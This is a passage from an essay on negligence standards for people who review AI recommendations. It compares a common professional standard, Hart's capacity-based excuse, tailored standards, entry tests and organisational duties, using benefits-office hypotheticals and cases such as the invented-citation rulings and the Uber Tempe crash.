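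Choi argues that an occupation should get this treatment if it meets three conditions: its practitioners must use considerable judgment because the science is uncertain, bad outcomes are unavoidable even when they work competently, and society needs the service anyway. Degrees, licences and codes of ethics do not decide whether it qualifies. He finds AI modellers, the people who build and train AI systems, a close case. Some of their choices rest on trial and error, and their systems will inevitably cause some harm. But in 2024 he did not think society depended on AI services as it does on medicine. He compared them to early aviation, which American law treated as so hazardous that operators paid for crashes regardless of fault, and he favoured strict liability for the time being. He expected the question to come up again once AI became an ordinary part of life.

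Only some overseers pass the same test. A radiologist checking an AI reading of a brain scan meets all three conditions. The benefits reviewer provides an essential service, and some errors will get past anyone, but most of the work does not involve uncertain science. A judge can tell whether a payslip shows $1,600 or $1,900, so there is little reason to let benefits reviewers decide among themselves how much checking is enough.

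Judging overseers only by industry custom would be risky. In Jotwell, a journal of reviews of legal scholarship, Rebecca Crootof points out that under such a rule OpenAI could credibly argue that it does far more than most similar companies to prevent harm, and so owes nothing further. A benefits office could likewise defend allowing less than three minutes for each file if every other office did the same. This argument fails under the ordinary standard of reasonable care. Choi notes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that complying with industry standards is no defence when the whole industry lags behind acceptable precautions. *Bolitho* similarly allows English judges to reject common practice, though more cautiously.

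Crootof also asks whether one standard has to govern everything a person does. She notes that a pharmacist who accidentally misfills a prescription is judged by ordinary care, even though much of medicine is left to professional custom. Oversight could be divided the same way, with professional custom governing how a radiologist interprets an ambiguous shadow on a scan and ordinary care governing whether the radiologist must open the scan before approving the report.

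*Wilsher* suggests that the standard could be tied to the overseer's post, even though overseers have no profession of their own. A court could then ask what the post requires, without deciding whether overseers are caseworkers or AI specialists. In the benefits office, the post would require the knowledge of an ordinary qualified caseworker, plus the training that a competent office would give on this system's known faults. The caseworker would need to know about the missing pages, but not how the model works internally.

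### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts have already dealt with professionals who approved faulty AI output. Chatbots sometimes invent legal cases, and lawyers have cited them in court without looking them up. The leading English decision is the High Court's *R (on the application of Frederick Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two such incidents together.

In the first, Sarah Forey, a barrister still in training, cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a homeless man. She denied using AI. The judges thought she had either used it and been untruthful, or included the fake cases deliberately. In the second, a solicitor relied on legal research his client had done partly with AI tools. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading the papers, and many of the real cases did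 not support the point they were cited for.

The High Court of Justice held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check it against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before relying on it. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on others' AI research, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work they rely on. It applies even to lawyers who are unfamiliar with AI. Forey's side said she lacked access to textbooks and subscription databases, but the judges considered this marginal mitigation at best because the National Archives' website is free.

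The judges did consider her inexperience when deciding how to respond to the breach. They found enough evidence to begin proceedings for contempt of court, which can lead to prison, but decided against it, partly because she was extremely junior, was apparently working beyond her competence, and might have been badly supervised. They still referred her to her regulator, which they also asked to examine her supervision. They completely cleared a paralegal on the case because she had passed every problem to the lawyers responsible and followed their instructions. As in *Wilsher*, a junior person could meet the standard by referring problems to someone more senior.

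American judges have reached similar conclusions. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty after a lawyer cited invented cases and then asked ChatGPT to summarise them instead of looking them up. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a California judge criticised lawyers at K&L Gates, a large firm, for failing to check research that another firm had sent them. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case. One had added citations from ChatGPT, and the other two had let the filings go out in their names without checking them.

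In September 2025, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free* for filing a brief full of invented quotations. He had used ChatGPT to polish his writing and said he had not known that it might make things up. The court held that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation in a filing. It also declined to award costs to the opposing side, whose lawyers had not noticed the invented quotations either.

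These decisions support a uniform duty to verify, but they are easier cases than the benefits office. Most concern duties that lawyers owe to courts, not claims for compensation by people they have harmed. Looking up a citation takes minutes and hardly any skill, so the lawyers who failed to do it resemble B. None of these courts had to decide how to treat a lawyer like A, who looks up every case, reads it and honestly misunderstands it.

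### When the overseer could not have foreseen the error

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, doubts that negligence law can work for people who rely on AI recommendations. He does not want to excuse these users, because if using AI moved all responsibility to the manufacturer, people could escape their duties by buying a more advanced computer. But negligence law holds people liable only for harm they could have foreseen and prevented by taking more care. Many AI tools are useful because they find patterns that people cannot see, and a person who cannot see the pattern often cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. Working with machines also exposes the limits of people's attention and memory. If unforeseeable errors become the norm, Selbst argues, the law "ceases to function" and injured people go uncompensated.

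With most technologies, courts learn over time what counts as careful use. Selbst fears this may not happen with AI, because companies keep their systems secret and the tools change quickly and behave differently in different settings. He thinks legislators will at least have to require systems that people can interpret and inspect.

Choi's *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* offers part of a reply. Choi observes that the law does not require developers to foresee exactly how an injury will happen, as long as they should have foreseen its general nature. The same can be said of overseers. A reviewer may not know why the system misread a particular payslip, but in an office where one recommendation in 25 is wrong, the reviewer should expect some errors.

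Foreseeing an error isn't enough, because there must also be something the overseer could reasonably do about it. In the citation cases, a lawyer could discover that a case was not in the database without knowing why the chatbot invented it. The benefits reviewer can compare the recommendation with the payslip. Selbst's objection has much less force in work like this, where an independent source shows whether the output is right. It remains strong when there is no such source, for instance when a program predicts a disease from features of a scan that no radiologist can see. An ordinary radiologist would have noticed nothing wrong, so the patient's claim would fail. A common standard can require the radiologist to order a second test if one exists, but it can't require them to see those features.

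### Reviewers A and B under the standard

B is in breach because she approved the recommendation without opening the file, which contained the evidence and which an ordinary qualified reviewer would have opened. Her ability is no defence, and neither is having caught as many errors that day as an ordinary reviewer, because the errors she caught in other files do not help a family that lost its income because nobody read its file.

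A is in breach too, though a court would need more evidence to establish it. A negligence claim concerns one file, and even the ordinary reviewer misses 2 errors in 8, so A's catch rate of 50% is not itself a breach. If A misses those same 2 errors and 2 others, only the other 2 misses fall below the standard. The family would have to show that an ordinary reviewer would have caught the error in its file, probably through evidence from experienced caseworkers who had looked at it. In the invented case an ordinary reviewer would have caught it, so A fell below the standard even though he read everything and tried.

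Asking for help would have given A his best defence. If he had told a senior colleague that he was unsure about the file, he might have met the standard, as the junior doctor in *Wilsher* did. But people ask for help when they notice a difficulty, and A did not notice one.

The office's quota may explain why the ordinary reviewer catches only 6, but not why A did worse than colleagues working at the same speed. If the quota leaves too little time for anyone to check a file properly, a court could find the whole office's practice unreasonable, though it would be strange to make that finding against A.

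### A rule for the benefits office

A human-in-the-loop rule based on this standard might read as follows:

1. No AI recommendation to refuse, reduce or stop a payment takes effect until a designated reviewer has opened the file, compared the recommendation with the original documents and recorded a decision.
2. The reviewer must use the skill and care of an ordinary qualified caseworker who has had proper training on the system's known faults. Inexperience and unfamiliarity with AI do not lower this standard.
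3. A reviewer who cannot judge a recommendation must refer it to someone who can. A prompt referral meets the standard.
4. Following the office's usual practice is evidence of care, but it is no defence if the practice leaves an obvious risk unchecked.
5. Experience, workload and supervision may affect the penalty for a breach. They do not excuse a reviewer from opening the file.

The first clause turns a general duty of care into a duty to do something specific. Holmes expected courts to make this change as they gained experience, and the English judges made it for lawyers by telling them to check authoritative sources. B would fail to meet the clause on the day of her lapse. The clause would also help define the AI Act's "necessary competence", because an employer would know what its reviewers had to be able to do.

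The second clause is harder to apply, because somebody has to find out what an ordinary qualified caseworker catches. It is also more useful for settling claims than for preventing harm, since nobody would see A's weakness in the office's logs before a family suffered from it.

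## The case for judging each overseer by what he or she can detect

The standard could take account of each overseer's own ability in two very different ways. It could excuse overseers for missing errors they could not have noticed, which could spare A the blame for an error he was unable to see. Or it could require overseers to show that they can catch a system's faults before they are allowed to oversee it, which could reveal A's weakness before it harms a family.

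The excuse protects the overseer after harm has happened, while the entry condition applies beforehand and protects the people whose files are under review. People sometimes confuse the two because an overseer's ability decides both. A would escape blame under the excuse but lose his post under the entry condition.

### Hart's two questions

The best-known argument for the excuse comes from the Oxford legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). Hart was writing about crime, in reply to scholars who thought it unjust to punish negligence at all because negligent people do not realise that they are creating a risk. He argued that someone who did not think about a risk could often have done so. In a passage quoted in Greenberg's *But What Does that Say About Me?*, he wrote that people may fairly be punished if they had "the normal capacities, physical and mental"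 to obey the law and a fair opportunity to use them.

Brady (1972), in *Punishment for Negligence*, reproduces the test that Hart proposed. In substance, a court should ask:

1. Did the accused fail to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken?
2. Could the accused have taken those precautions, given his or her own mental and physical capacities?

Under a common professional standard, only the first question matters. Hart would allow punishment only if the answer to both questions is yes. He gave the example of a railway signalman who goes off to play cards and forgets about the 10:15 train. If the signalman has a normal memory and normal intelligence, he could have remembered the train, so forgetting it is no excuse, though it would be for a young child in the signal box.

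B is in much the same position as the signalman, because she could have opened the file and would have caught the error if she had. Disciplining her might also do some good. The threat of punishment can make people use abilities they already have, which is why Hart described it as "more like a goad than a guide", but it can't give A an ability he lacks.

### Could A have noticed the error?

Hart thought courts could answer his second question from evidence about a person's general capacities, such as earlier behaviour and the effect of previous instruction. For A, that evidence would be his results on other files and whether training had improved them. His catch rate of 50% is not enough to answer the question, because it could have at least two causes.

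Suppose again that 5 of the day's 8 errors are misapplied benefit rules and 3 are payslips with a missing second page. A might catch 4 of the 5 misapplied rules and never notice a missing page. If the family's file had a missing page, he could not have caught the error, at least without more training. If nobody had told him about the scanning fault, he also lacked a fair opportunity to catch it. Alternatively, A might have an even chance of catching an error of any type. He could then have caught this one, in the sense that he catches errors like it half the time, and Hart's test gives no clear answer.

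Greenberg criticizes Hart by arguing, drawing on work by Andrew Simester, that blame requires both the capacity to do better and a failure that shows ill will or too little concern for others. On this view, A is not to blame, even if he might have caught the error on another day, because he read the whole file and tried to get it right.

B's lapse probably shows too little concern for the family, but it may not. *Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) describes Hart's theory as requiring both the capacity to understand what matters in a situation and the capacity to control one's behaviour. If B skipped the file at the end of a shift that had left her too exhausted to concentrate, she would still have understood what mattered but might not have been able to control her behaviour. An employer that wants to blame her would have to show that the shift left her able to do the work.

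Hart's argument is about who deserves punishment. According to Nayfeld, in *Criminal Responsibility*, Hart based it on liberty and justice, not utility. The argument extends fairly naturally to dismissal for misconduct or a professional sanction, which also condemn the person. It extends less easily to compensation, because the family's loss is the same whether or not A deserves condemnation.

### The "reasonable you"

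Ben-Shahar and Porat do apply the idea to compensation. They would fit the standard of care to each defendant, treating each as a "pool of one" rather than comparing them with the average member of a group. The resulting standard can be more or less demanding than the ordinary one.

They distinguish two ways in which people differ. *Skill* is how easily someone can take a precaution, and *riskiness* is how likely someone is to cause harm at a given level of precaution. A driver who is good with technology is skilled because he or she can easily use a complicated safety device. A driver with poor eyesight is riskier than other drivers travelling at the same speed.

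Their numerical example concerns an accident that would cost the victim $100. For an average person, low care costs $6 and leaves a 22% chance of an accident, medium care costs $16 and leaves 10%, and high care costs $26 and leaves 2%. A skilled person pays half as much for each level of care, and an unskilled person pays half as much again. A safe person creates half the average risk at each level, and a risky person creates half as much again. Adding the cost of care to the expected harm gives these totals:

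| Type of person | Low care | Medium care | High care | Cheapest overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $28 | $26 | $28 | Medium |
| Skilled | $25 | $18 | $15 | High |
| Unskilled | $31 | $34 | $41 | Low |
| Safe | $17 | $21 | $27 | Low |
| Risky | $39 | $31 | $29 | High |

A court that had to choose one level of care for everyone would choose medium care, at an average total of $26. If half the population were skilled and half unskilled, fitting the standard to each group would reduce the average to $23. The reduction would be the same if half the population were safe and half risky.

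Under tailoring by skill, someone who is bad at taking a precaution should take less of it, while under tailoring by risk, someone who is more dangerous should take more. Ben-Shahar and Porat find tailoring by risk easier to defend, mainly because of its effect on victims. If everyone takes medium care, skilled and unskilled people both leave their victims with a 10% risk. Tailoring by skill changes this to 2% for victims of skilled people and 22% for victims of unskilled people, and a victim often cannot tell which kind of person is approaching. Tailoring by risk narrows the spread, because the risk from less dangerous people rises from 5% under a uniform standard to 11%, while the risk from more dangerous people falls from 15% to 3%.

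Tailoring the standard also affects who takes part in a dangerous activity. A person who meets the standard of care does not have to pay for the harm that remains. Lowering the standard for unskilled people raises that unpaid harm from $10 to $22, so more of them may take part when they should not. Tailoring by skill also weakens the incentive to become skilled. Raising the standard for risky people cuts the unpaid harm from $15 to $3. But tailoring by risk is less fair, since the risky person has to spend $26 on care and the safe person only $6, even if neither chose to be risky or safe.

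A is both unskilled and risky. He might need twice as long as a colleague to find the same errors, and at the normal pace he misses more of them. Ben-Shahar and Porat say that such a person should do less of the precaution he is bad at and more of something else. For A, that could mean passing certain files to a second reviewer. Under their standard, he could be in breach if he knew that he tended to miss a certain kind of error and still approved one of those files alone.

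But A may not know how well he detects errors. Ben-Shahar and Porat argue that people usually find a personal standard easier to anticipate than a uniform one, because they know their own abilities better than they know the average. They acknowledge exceptions, such as new drivers. A reviewer is probably another, because an error he misses looks to him the same as a correct recommendation. He would learn of his weakness only if someone checked his decisions and told him.

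### Where the law already makes allowances

Courts already adjust the standard to the individual in some cases. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, compares a child with a reasonably careful person of the same age, intelligence and experience. According to Jotwell, the Iowa Supreme Court described this as two steps in *Mastland v. Evans Furniture* (1993). The jury first decides what the particular child could perceive and avoid, then asks what a reasonable child with that capacity would have done. Courts often withdraw this allowance when a child does something normally reserved for adults. In *Dellwo v. Pearson* (1961), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a minor operating a car, aeroplane or powerboat must meet the adult standard.

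The Restatement similarly compares a physically disabled person with a reasonably careful person who has the same disability. A blind person need not look for a train before crossing the tracks. But a disability can also increase what the law requires. Ben-Shahar and Porat suggest that a paralysed driver might have to install special steering or brakes.

These examples do not help A much. Dorfman (2017), in *Negligence and Accommodation*, argues that courts generally hold defendants to a fixed level of care but judge injured people by their own capacities. The Jotwell review of a draft of his article reports that he found no case in which a court allowed for a defendant's physical disability. Unlike the blind pedestrian, who endangers mainly himself, A endangers the families whose files he reads. The Restatement also says that courts generally ignore below-average judgment, knowledge or skill.

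Section 12 of the Restatement, however, treats skills or knowledge beyond most people's as circumstances to consider in deciding whether someone acted with reasonable care. In *Everett v. Bucky Warren* (1978), a Massachusetts court held a hockey coach to a higher standard because of his experience. New York's highest court ruled in *Toth v. Community Hospital at Glen Cove* (1968) that a doctor must use whatever superior knowledge and skill he has. Courts do not apply the principle consistently, though. In *Capital Raceway Promotions v. Smith* (1974), a Maryland court approved an instruction not to hold a professional racing driver to a higher standard.

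Hart's test, full tailoring and the superior-skill rule therefore have different consequences for the two reviewers. Suppose A's 4 catches are among the 6 errors that the ordinary reviewer catches, and those 6 are among B's 7. The table shows how many of the 8 errors each person would be at fault for missing:

| Rule | A | Ordinary reviewer | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common professional standard | 6 | 6 | 6 |
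| Hart's two questions | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Standard fitted fully to ability | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Standard raised for ability but never lowered | 6 | 6 | 7 |

The figures simplify the superior-skill rule, because even a careful person with B's skill would sometimes miss the seventh error. B is at fault under all four rules for the error in the family's file, because both she and an ordinary reviewer would have caught it.

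### What the excuse costs the family

If A is not at fault, the family may have nobody to claim against. An employer is usually liable for an employee's negligence only if the employee was negligent, so excusing A could remove the family's simplest claim against the office. Ben-Shahar and Porat concede they cannot show that full tailoring would leave victims safer or better compensated overall. They offer a hybrid in which each person must meet the ordinary standard or his or her own, whichever is higher. Victims would have little reason to object to that, but it would not excuse an overseer like A, who tried and failed to meet the ordinary standard.

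Another answer is to separate blame from compensation. In *Reasonable You*, a commentary on a later book in favour of personalised law, Steel points out that punishment condemns a person and so requires a blameworthy wrong, whereas compensation may require only a breach of duty. A legal system could therefore decline to punish A and still compensate the family under the common standard. This seems the best way to preserve Hart's point without leaving families uncompensated.

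Some legal philosophers object even when compensation is available from another source. Under the theory of corrective justice, negligence law treats the person who creates a risk and the person exposed to it as equals. If the first person's duty shrank with his ability, he alone would set the terms of the other's protection. As Jotwell explains the argument, a clumsy farmer's neighbours would have to take extra precautions because of his clumsiness. A family at the benefits office couldn't take such precautions, because it doesn't know who will read its file.

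Ben-Shahar and Porat reply that nobody can define a reasonable risk without considering what it costs to reduce it. If a new technology made a precaution ten times cheaper, victims would be entitled to expect more of it. They add that the objection does not apply to raising the standard for skilled people, because that gives victims more protection. Steel defends tailoring on grounds of equality. In the numerical example, medium care costs a skilled person $8 and an unskilled person $24, so a uniform standard requires three times the sacrifice from the unskilled person. If what we owe others depends on the cost to us, a uniform standard does not treat the two equally.

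Dorfman understands equality differently, arguing that the law rightly lets the victim set the terms by assessing the defendant strictly and the victim generously. At the benefits office, this would mean holding A to the ordinary standard while making allowances for a claimant who missed a mistake in a letter because she reads poorly. Dorfman bases the asymmetry on the difference between a victim's life and limb and a defendant's freedom of action, so it applies more directly to a missed brain haemorrhage than to a stopped payment. Still, a family with no other income may suffer more than financial harm, and it seems reasonable to give its interests more weight than A's interest in working at his own level.

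### Able reviewers and weak recruits

Full tailoring looks harsh on B for a different reason. Suppose she reads a file carefully but misses an error of a kind she normally catches and the ordinary reviewer does not. She could be at fault even though a less able colleague who missed the same error would not be. Ben-Shahar and Porat reply that more able people can meet a higher standard at less cost. In their example, the costs of care under tailoring are $13 for the skilled person and $9 for the unskilled one, a much smaller gap than the one between $8 and $24.

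That is a reasonable reply if the skill is a natural gift. If B acquired it by studying in the evenings, the higher standard takes away part of what she worked for. Ben-Shahar and Porat answer that skilled people tend to enjoy other social advantages, but a particular benefits reviewer may have few of them, so this is a weak reason to impose a heavier duty on her. The superior-skill rule is easier to defend if it only requires B to use what she knows when it is relevant. If she recognises a fault that her colleagues would overlook, she should not be able to approve the recommendation on the ground that they would have approved it too.

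Excusing overseers for low ability also gives employers a reason to appoint less able people. Ben-Shahar and Porat accept that a firm might prefer less skilled employees for risky work if this lowered the standard it had to meet. They suggest basing the standard on what would be a reasonable hiring policy for the firm, but admit that such a policy would be very hard to define. A court would have to decide how many good reviewers an office could have recruited at the salary it offered, and whether it should have offered more. An entry condition avoids that inquiry because it bars the office from assigning the weak reviewer to the work.

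### Ability as an entry condition

The law often restricts who may do a dangerous activity instead of adjusting the standard for those who do it. Blind people may not drive, however careful they are. American courts can also hold people liable for supplying equipment to someone they know is likely to use it dangerously because of inexperience. An entry condition for overseers would follow the same approach.

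An individual test can use the same pass mark for everyone. The office could require each reviewer to catch at least 75% of errors, the ordinary reviewer's rate, and the test would still be individual because each reviewer would have to show that he or she met the mark. This fits the individual reading of "necessary competence" in the AI Act.

With a catch rate of 50%, A fails. This is hard on him, but it isn't an accusation of wrongdoing, any more than failing a driving test is. Hart's objection to punishing people for what they cannot help therefore has little force here. A may not have to leave the office, either. If he catches 4 of 5 misapplied rules but no missing pages, he passes the 75% mark for files without scanned payslips and could review those.

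B passes easily, at 87.5%, even though she approved a recommendation without opening the file. Passing shows what she can do when she tries, but it does not show that she always tries. Neither the entry condition nor the excuse is a complete standard by itself, but an office could adopt both, since the entry condition deals with A's weakness and the excuse leaves B open to blame.

### Two rules for the benefits office

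A rule that limits blame might read:

1. A reviewer must open and check every file, as under the common standard.
2. The office may not discipline a reviewer for missing an error that he or she could not have noticed, given his or her own abilities, training and the time available.
3. A reviewer who knows that he or she tends to miss a certain kind of error must refer files where it is likely to occur.
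4. The second clause does not reduce what the office owes the family.

B breaches the first clause, but A does not. The second clause protects A unless the evidence shows that he could have caught the error. The third would apply to him once his employer had told him about his weakness. Without the fourth, excusing A would leave the family to bear the loss.

A rule that sets an entry condition would be mostly about the office:

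1. The office may assign a person to review AI recommendations only if it has evidence that he or she catches at least 75% of this system's errors at the normal workload, and wrongly flags no more than 5% of correct recommendations.
2. A reviewer may qualify for some kinds of file and not others.
3. An approval by someone who has not qualified for that kind of file does not count as human review, and the recommendation does not take effect.
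4. The office must check again after a significant change to the system. A reviewer who no longer qualifies must stop reviewing the files concerned but has not committed misconduct.

The third clause gives the office a reason to comply, because an unqualified reviewer would leave it with decisions it could not use. (All of this assumes that a test can measure a person's catch rate fairly accurately.)

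Removing A would help families only if someone else did his work properly. Suppose the office has ten reviewers, A and nine ordinary ones. Each day they check 2,000 files, which contain 80 errors in total, and catch 58 of the errors. If A leaves and the other nine share his files, each has about 222 to review, and the time for each file falls from 2 minutes 24 seconds to about 2 minutes 10 seconds. At their old catch rate, the nine would catch 60 errors, two more than before. But if the faster pace pushed their catch rate below 72.5%, more errors would get through than when A was there.

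## The case for putting the duty on the organisation

Removing A helps families only if the office then handles his files well, and reviewers don't decide how it handles them. The office also sets the daily quota, chooses the software and decides how managers respond to overrides. Advocates of an organisational duty therefore argue that both personal standards apply to the wrong party. They accept that some reviewers are better than others, but they think workload, display, authority and system design largely determine what any reviewer can catch.

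Suppose again that A misses 1 of the day's 5 misapplied rules and all 3 errors caused by missing payslip pages. If the office replaced him with an ordinary reviewer, missed errors would fall from 4 to 2. If the provider repaired the scanning fault instead, A would miss only 1. The repair would also help every other office that uses the system.

Workload can matter as much as design. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were meant to help design better displays and didn't count missed errors. But if the experts had caught few errors under those conditions, that would have revealed little about their competence.

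### Policies that make a bad system look safe

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". According to Green, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, since they often accept bad advice from algorithms and override good advice. He argues that the policies therefore give officials false confidence in faulty systems and shift the blame for failures from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

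Green's main example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it, as did the police chief, who cited "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Green agrees that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. But the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

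With a system that bad, competent oversight would not have been enough. Suppose detectives catch 75% of false matches, the same rate as the ordinary benefits reviewer, and never reject a true one. Out of 100 matches, they would approve 24 false ones and 4 true ones, so six in seven approved matches would be false. At the benefits office, the same catch rate leaves only about 1% of approved recommendations wrong, and the difference comes entirely from the system each organisation chose.

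Green would make agencies justify that choice in two stages. An agency would first have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it effectively, using evidence from experiments in which people work with the algorithm. None of the policies he examined required such experiments before use. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Regulators would assume that human oversight did not work until an agency proved otherwise.

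That assumption may be too pessimistic for the benefits office. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can check when the decision is made, whereas a benefits reviewer can compare a recommendation with a payslip. But Green's proposal doesn't depend on the assumption, because an office whose reviewers do catch errors should be able to demonstrate it.

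### What is the person there to do?

Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that policymakers should regulate the whole arrangement of person and machine instead of "carelessly placing a human in the loop". They call the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers notice that an algorithm lacks some human ability, add a person who has it, and assume the combination will have the strengths of both.

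Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that the person might have. These include correcting errors, acting as a backstop when the system fails, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the people it affects, slowing the process down and taking responsibility for the result.

The appropriate standard depends on the role. A reviewer whose job is to correct errors needs a catch rate of 75%, but a caseworker who explains a decision to a distressed claimant may not, though they do need patience and a good grasp of the rules. Someone appointed just to take responsibility needs no ability to detect errors, but appointing such a person would do nothing for the families. A and B cannot choose among these roles, so the office should have to say which ones it has given them and provide what those roles require.

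### Blame for the nearest person

An overseer can end up bearing responsibility without anybody having planned it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* protects the reputation of the technology at the expense of the nearest operator, who had only limited control over it.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor without human failures,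 but it also described systemic problems at the plant. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and press reports blamed the computer rather than the technicians. Elish points out that the technicians could tell that the machine had malfunctioned only from patients' complaints of pain, and that investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story became public. She is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Her cases are a good reason to investigate the organisation before judging the operator, but they don't show that the operator is never at fault.

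### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the official findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News. Uber had disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically. The newsletter article *Blind Spot* reports that the system alerted the driver only about a fifth of a second before the impact. Uber's software also disabled Volvo's own automatic braking in autonomous mode.

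The National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB's) *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of safeguards against complacency. The company could have checked video of its drivers but rarely did, and less than five months before the crash it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. According to Fortune, the unit running the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan.

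A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime, and the company settled with Herzberg's family. In 2020 Arizona charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was more like B than A, because she could have prevented the harm by looking up. Few people would say she did nothing wrong. But Uber had given one person a monotonous job in which attention predictably lapses, removed the colleague who might have noticed, and seldom checked. Punishing her changed none of those conditions. The investigators also made a recommendation about what organisations testing such vehicles should have to do, and the national road safety regulator replied to it (NHTSA, 2020).

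### Awareness and its limits

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) compares the provider's duty to enable awareness of automation bias with psychological findings on its causes. The provider controls the display and the instructions, but fatigue, workload, training and the social environment also contribute to the bias, and the deployer mostly controls those.

If a provider only adds a warning to the manual, a reviewer who has read it still has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each file. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the provider's measures should have to work, and that deployers should share the duty because they control many of the causes. They find support for this shared duty in Article 26(2), though the Act does not state it expressly. They also want the European technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias, so that the required measures change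 as the evidence does.

Enforcement would be difficult because a single wrong approval rarely shows that automation bias caused it. A reviewer may miss an error for other reasons, and sometimes nobody can establish what the right decision was, for example when people disagree about whether a selection process was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions, including time stamps that might show lapses of attention. This suggests basing an organisation's duty on conditions an inspector can observe, such as the time allowed for each file, rather than on a reviewer's state of mind.

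### Htin's three duties

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin starts from the Hand formula, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the expected loss (*B* < *P* × *L*). The formula works only if a court can estimate the burden.

When a program finds tumours from patterns in a scan that no doctor can see, the burden of checking its result is effectively infinite. No expected loss can exceed that burden, so under the formula the doctor is never negligent. Developers face a similar difficulty, since they cannot inspect billions of parameters to make sure that a system never fails in an unusual case. Htin fears that without a usable figure for the burden, courts will reason backwards from the accident and assume that somebody failed to take a precaution. Overseers could then be liable always or never, and either way they would not know what to do.

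His solution is to replace the overseer's open-ended effort with steps that organisations can list, cost and document:

1. **The deployer must design the collaboration.** It should build in tasks that keep people alert, such as having a judge record their reasoning before seeing a risk score. It should also show staff when the system is uncertain and train them on how it fails.
2. **The developer must show that the system is robust.** If an AI system causes harm that nobody can explain, a court should presume that the developer was negligent unless it followed a recognised standard for managing risk.
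3. **Both must keep watching after release.** Developers should fix faults as they emerge, and deployers should report serious failures and near misses to a central database. The reports would help courts estimate the probability of harm, and a fault that had appeared often enough would no longer be unforeseeable.

Htin also relies on the economic principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. At the benefits office, doubling the time for 200 files would cost another $600 a day. One wrong decision costs a family the same amount, so the extra time would be worthwhile if it helped the reviewer catch, on average, more than one extra error a day. A can't allow himself more time because he does not set the quota. The office can change the quota, and it can also run a trial to test whether the extra time helps.

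Some of the steps rest on weaker evidence than others. Htin would make it a breach of duty to use an opaque system in high-stakes work without aids such as saliency maps, which highlight the data that most influenced an output. But Green cites experiments in which explanations did not improve people's use of algorithms and sometimes increased their trust in wrong advice. There is better evidence for asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer. The defence of following a recognised standard is also open to abuse. A developer could have complete risk-management documents for a system that nobody can oversee, so a court should treat the documents as evidence of care rather than proof of it.

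### What the Product Liability Directive adds

Htin sees a precedent for his second duty in the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, but the two differ. The Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, including software, whether or not they were careless. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court must presume some of this in certain circumstances:

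| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when required, the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or it obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use |
| A causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that what the court is to presume is likely |

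Htin's summary leaves out that the claimant must show likelihood, which makes the last presumption sound more favourable to claimants than it is. The manufacturer can rebut all of the presumptions.

Nobody can rely on these presumptions yet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market or enter service after that date. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

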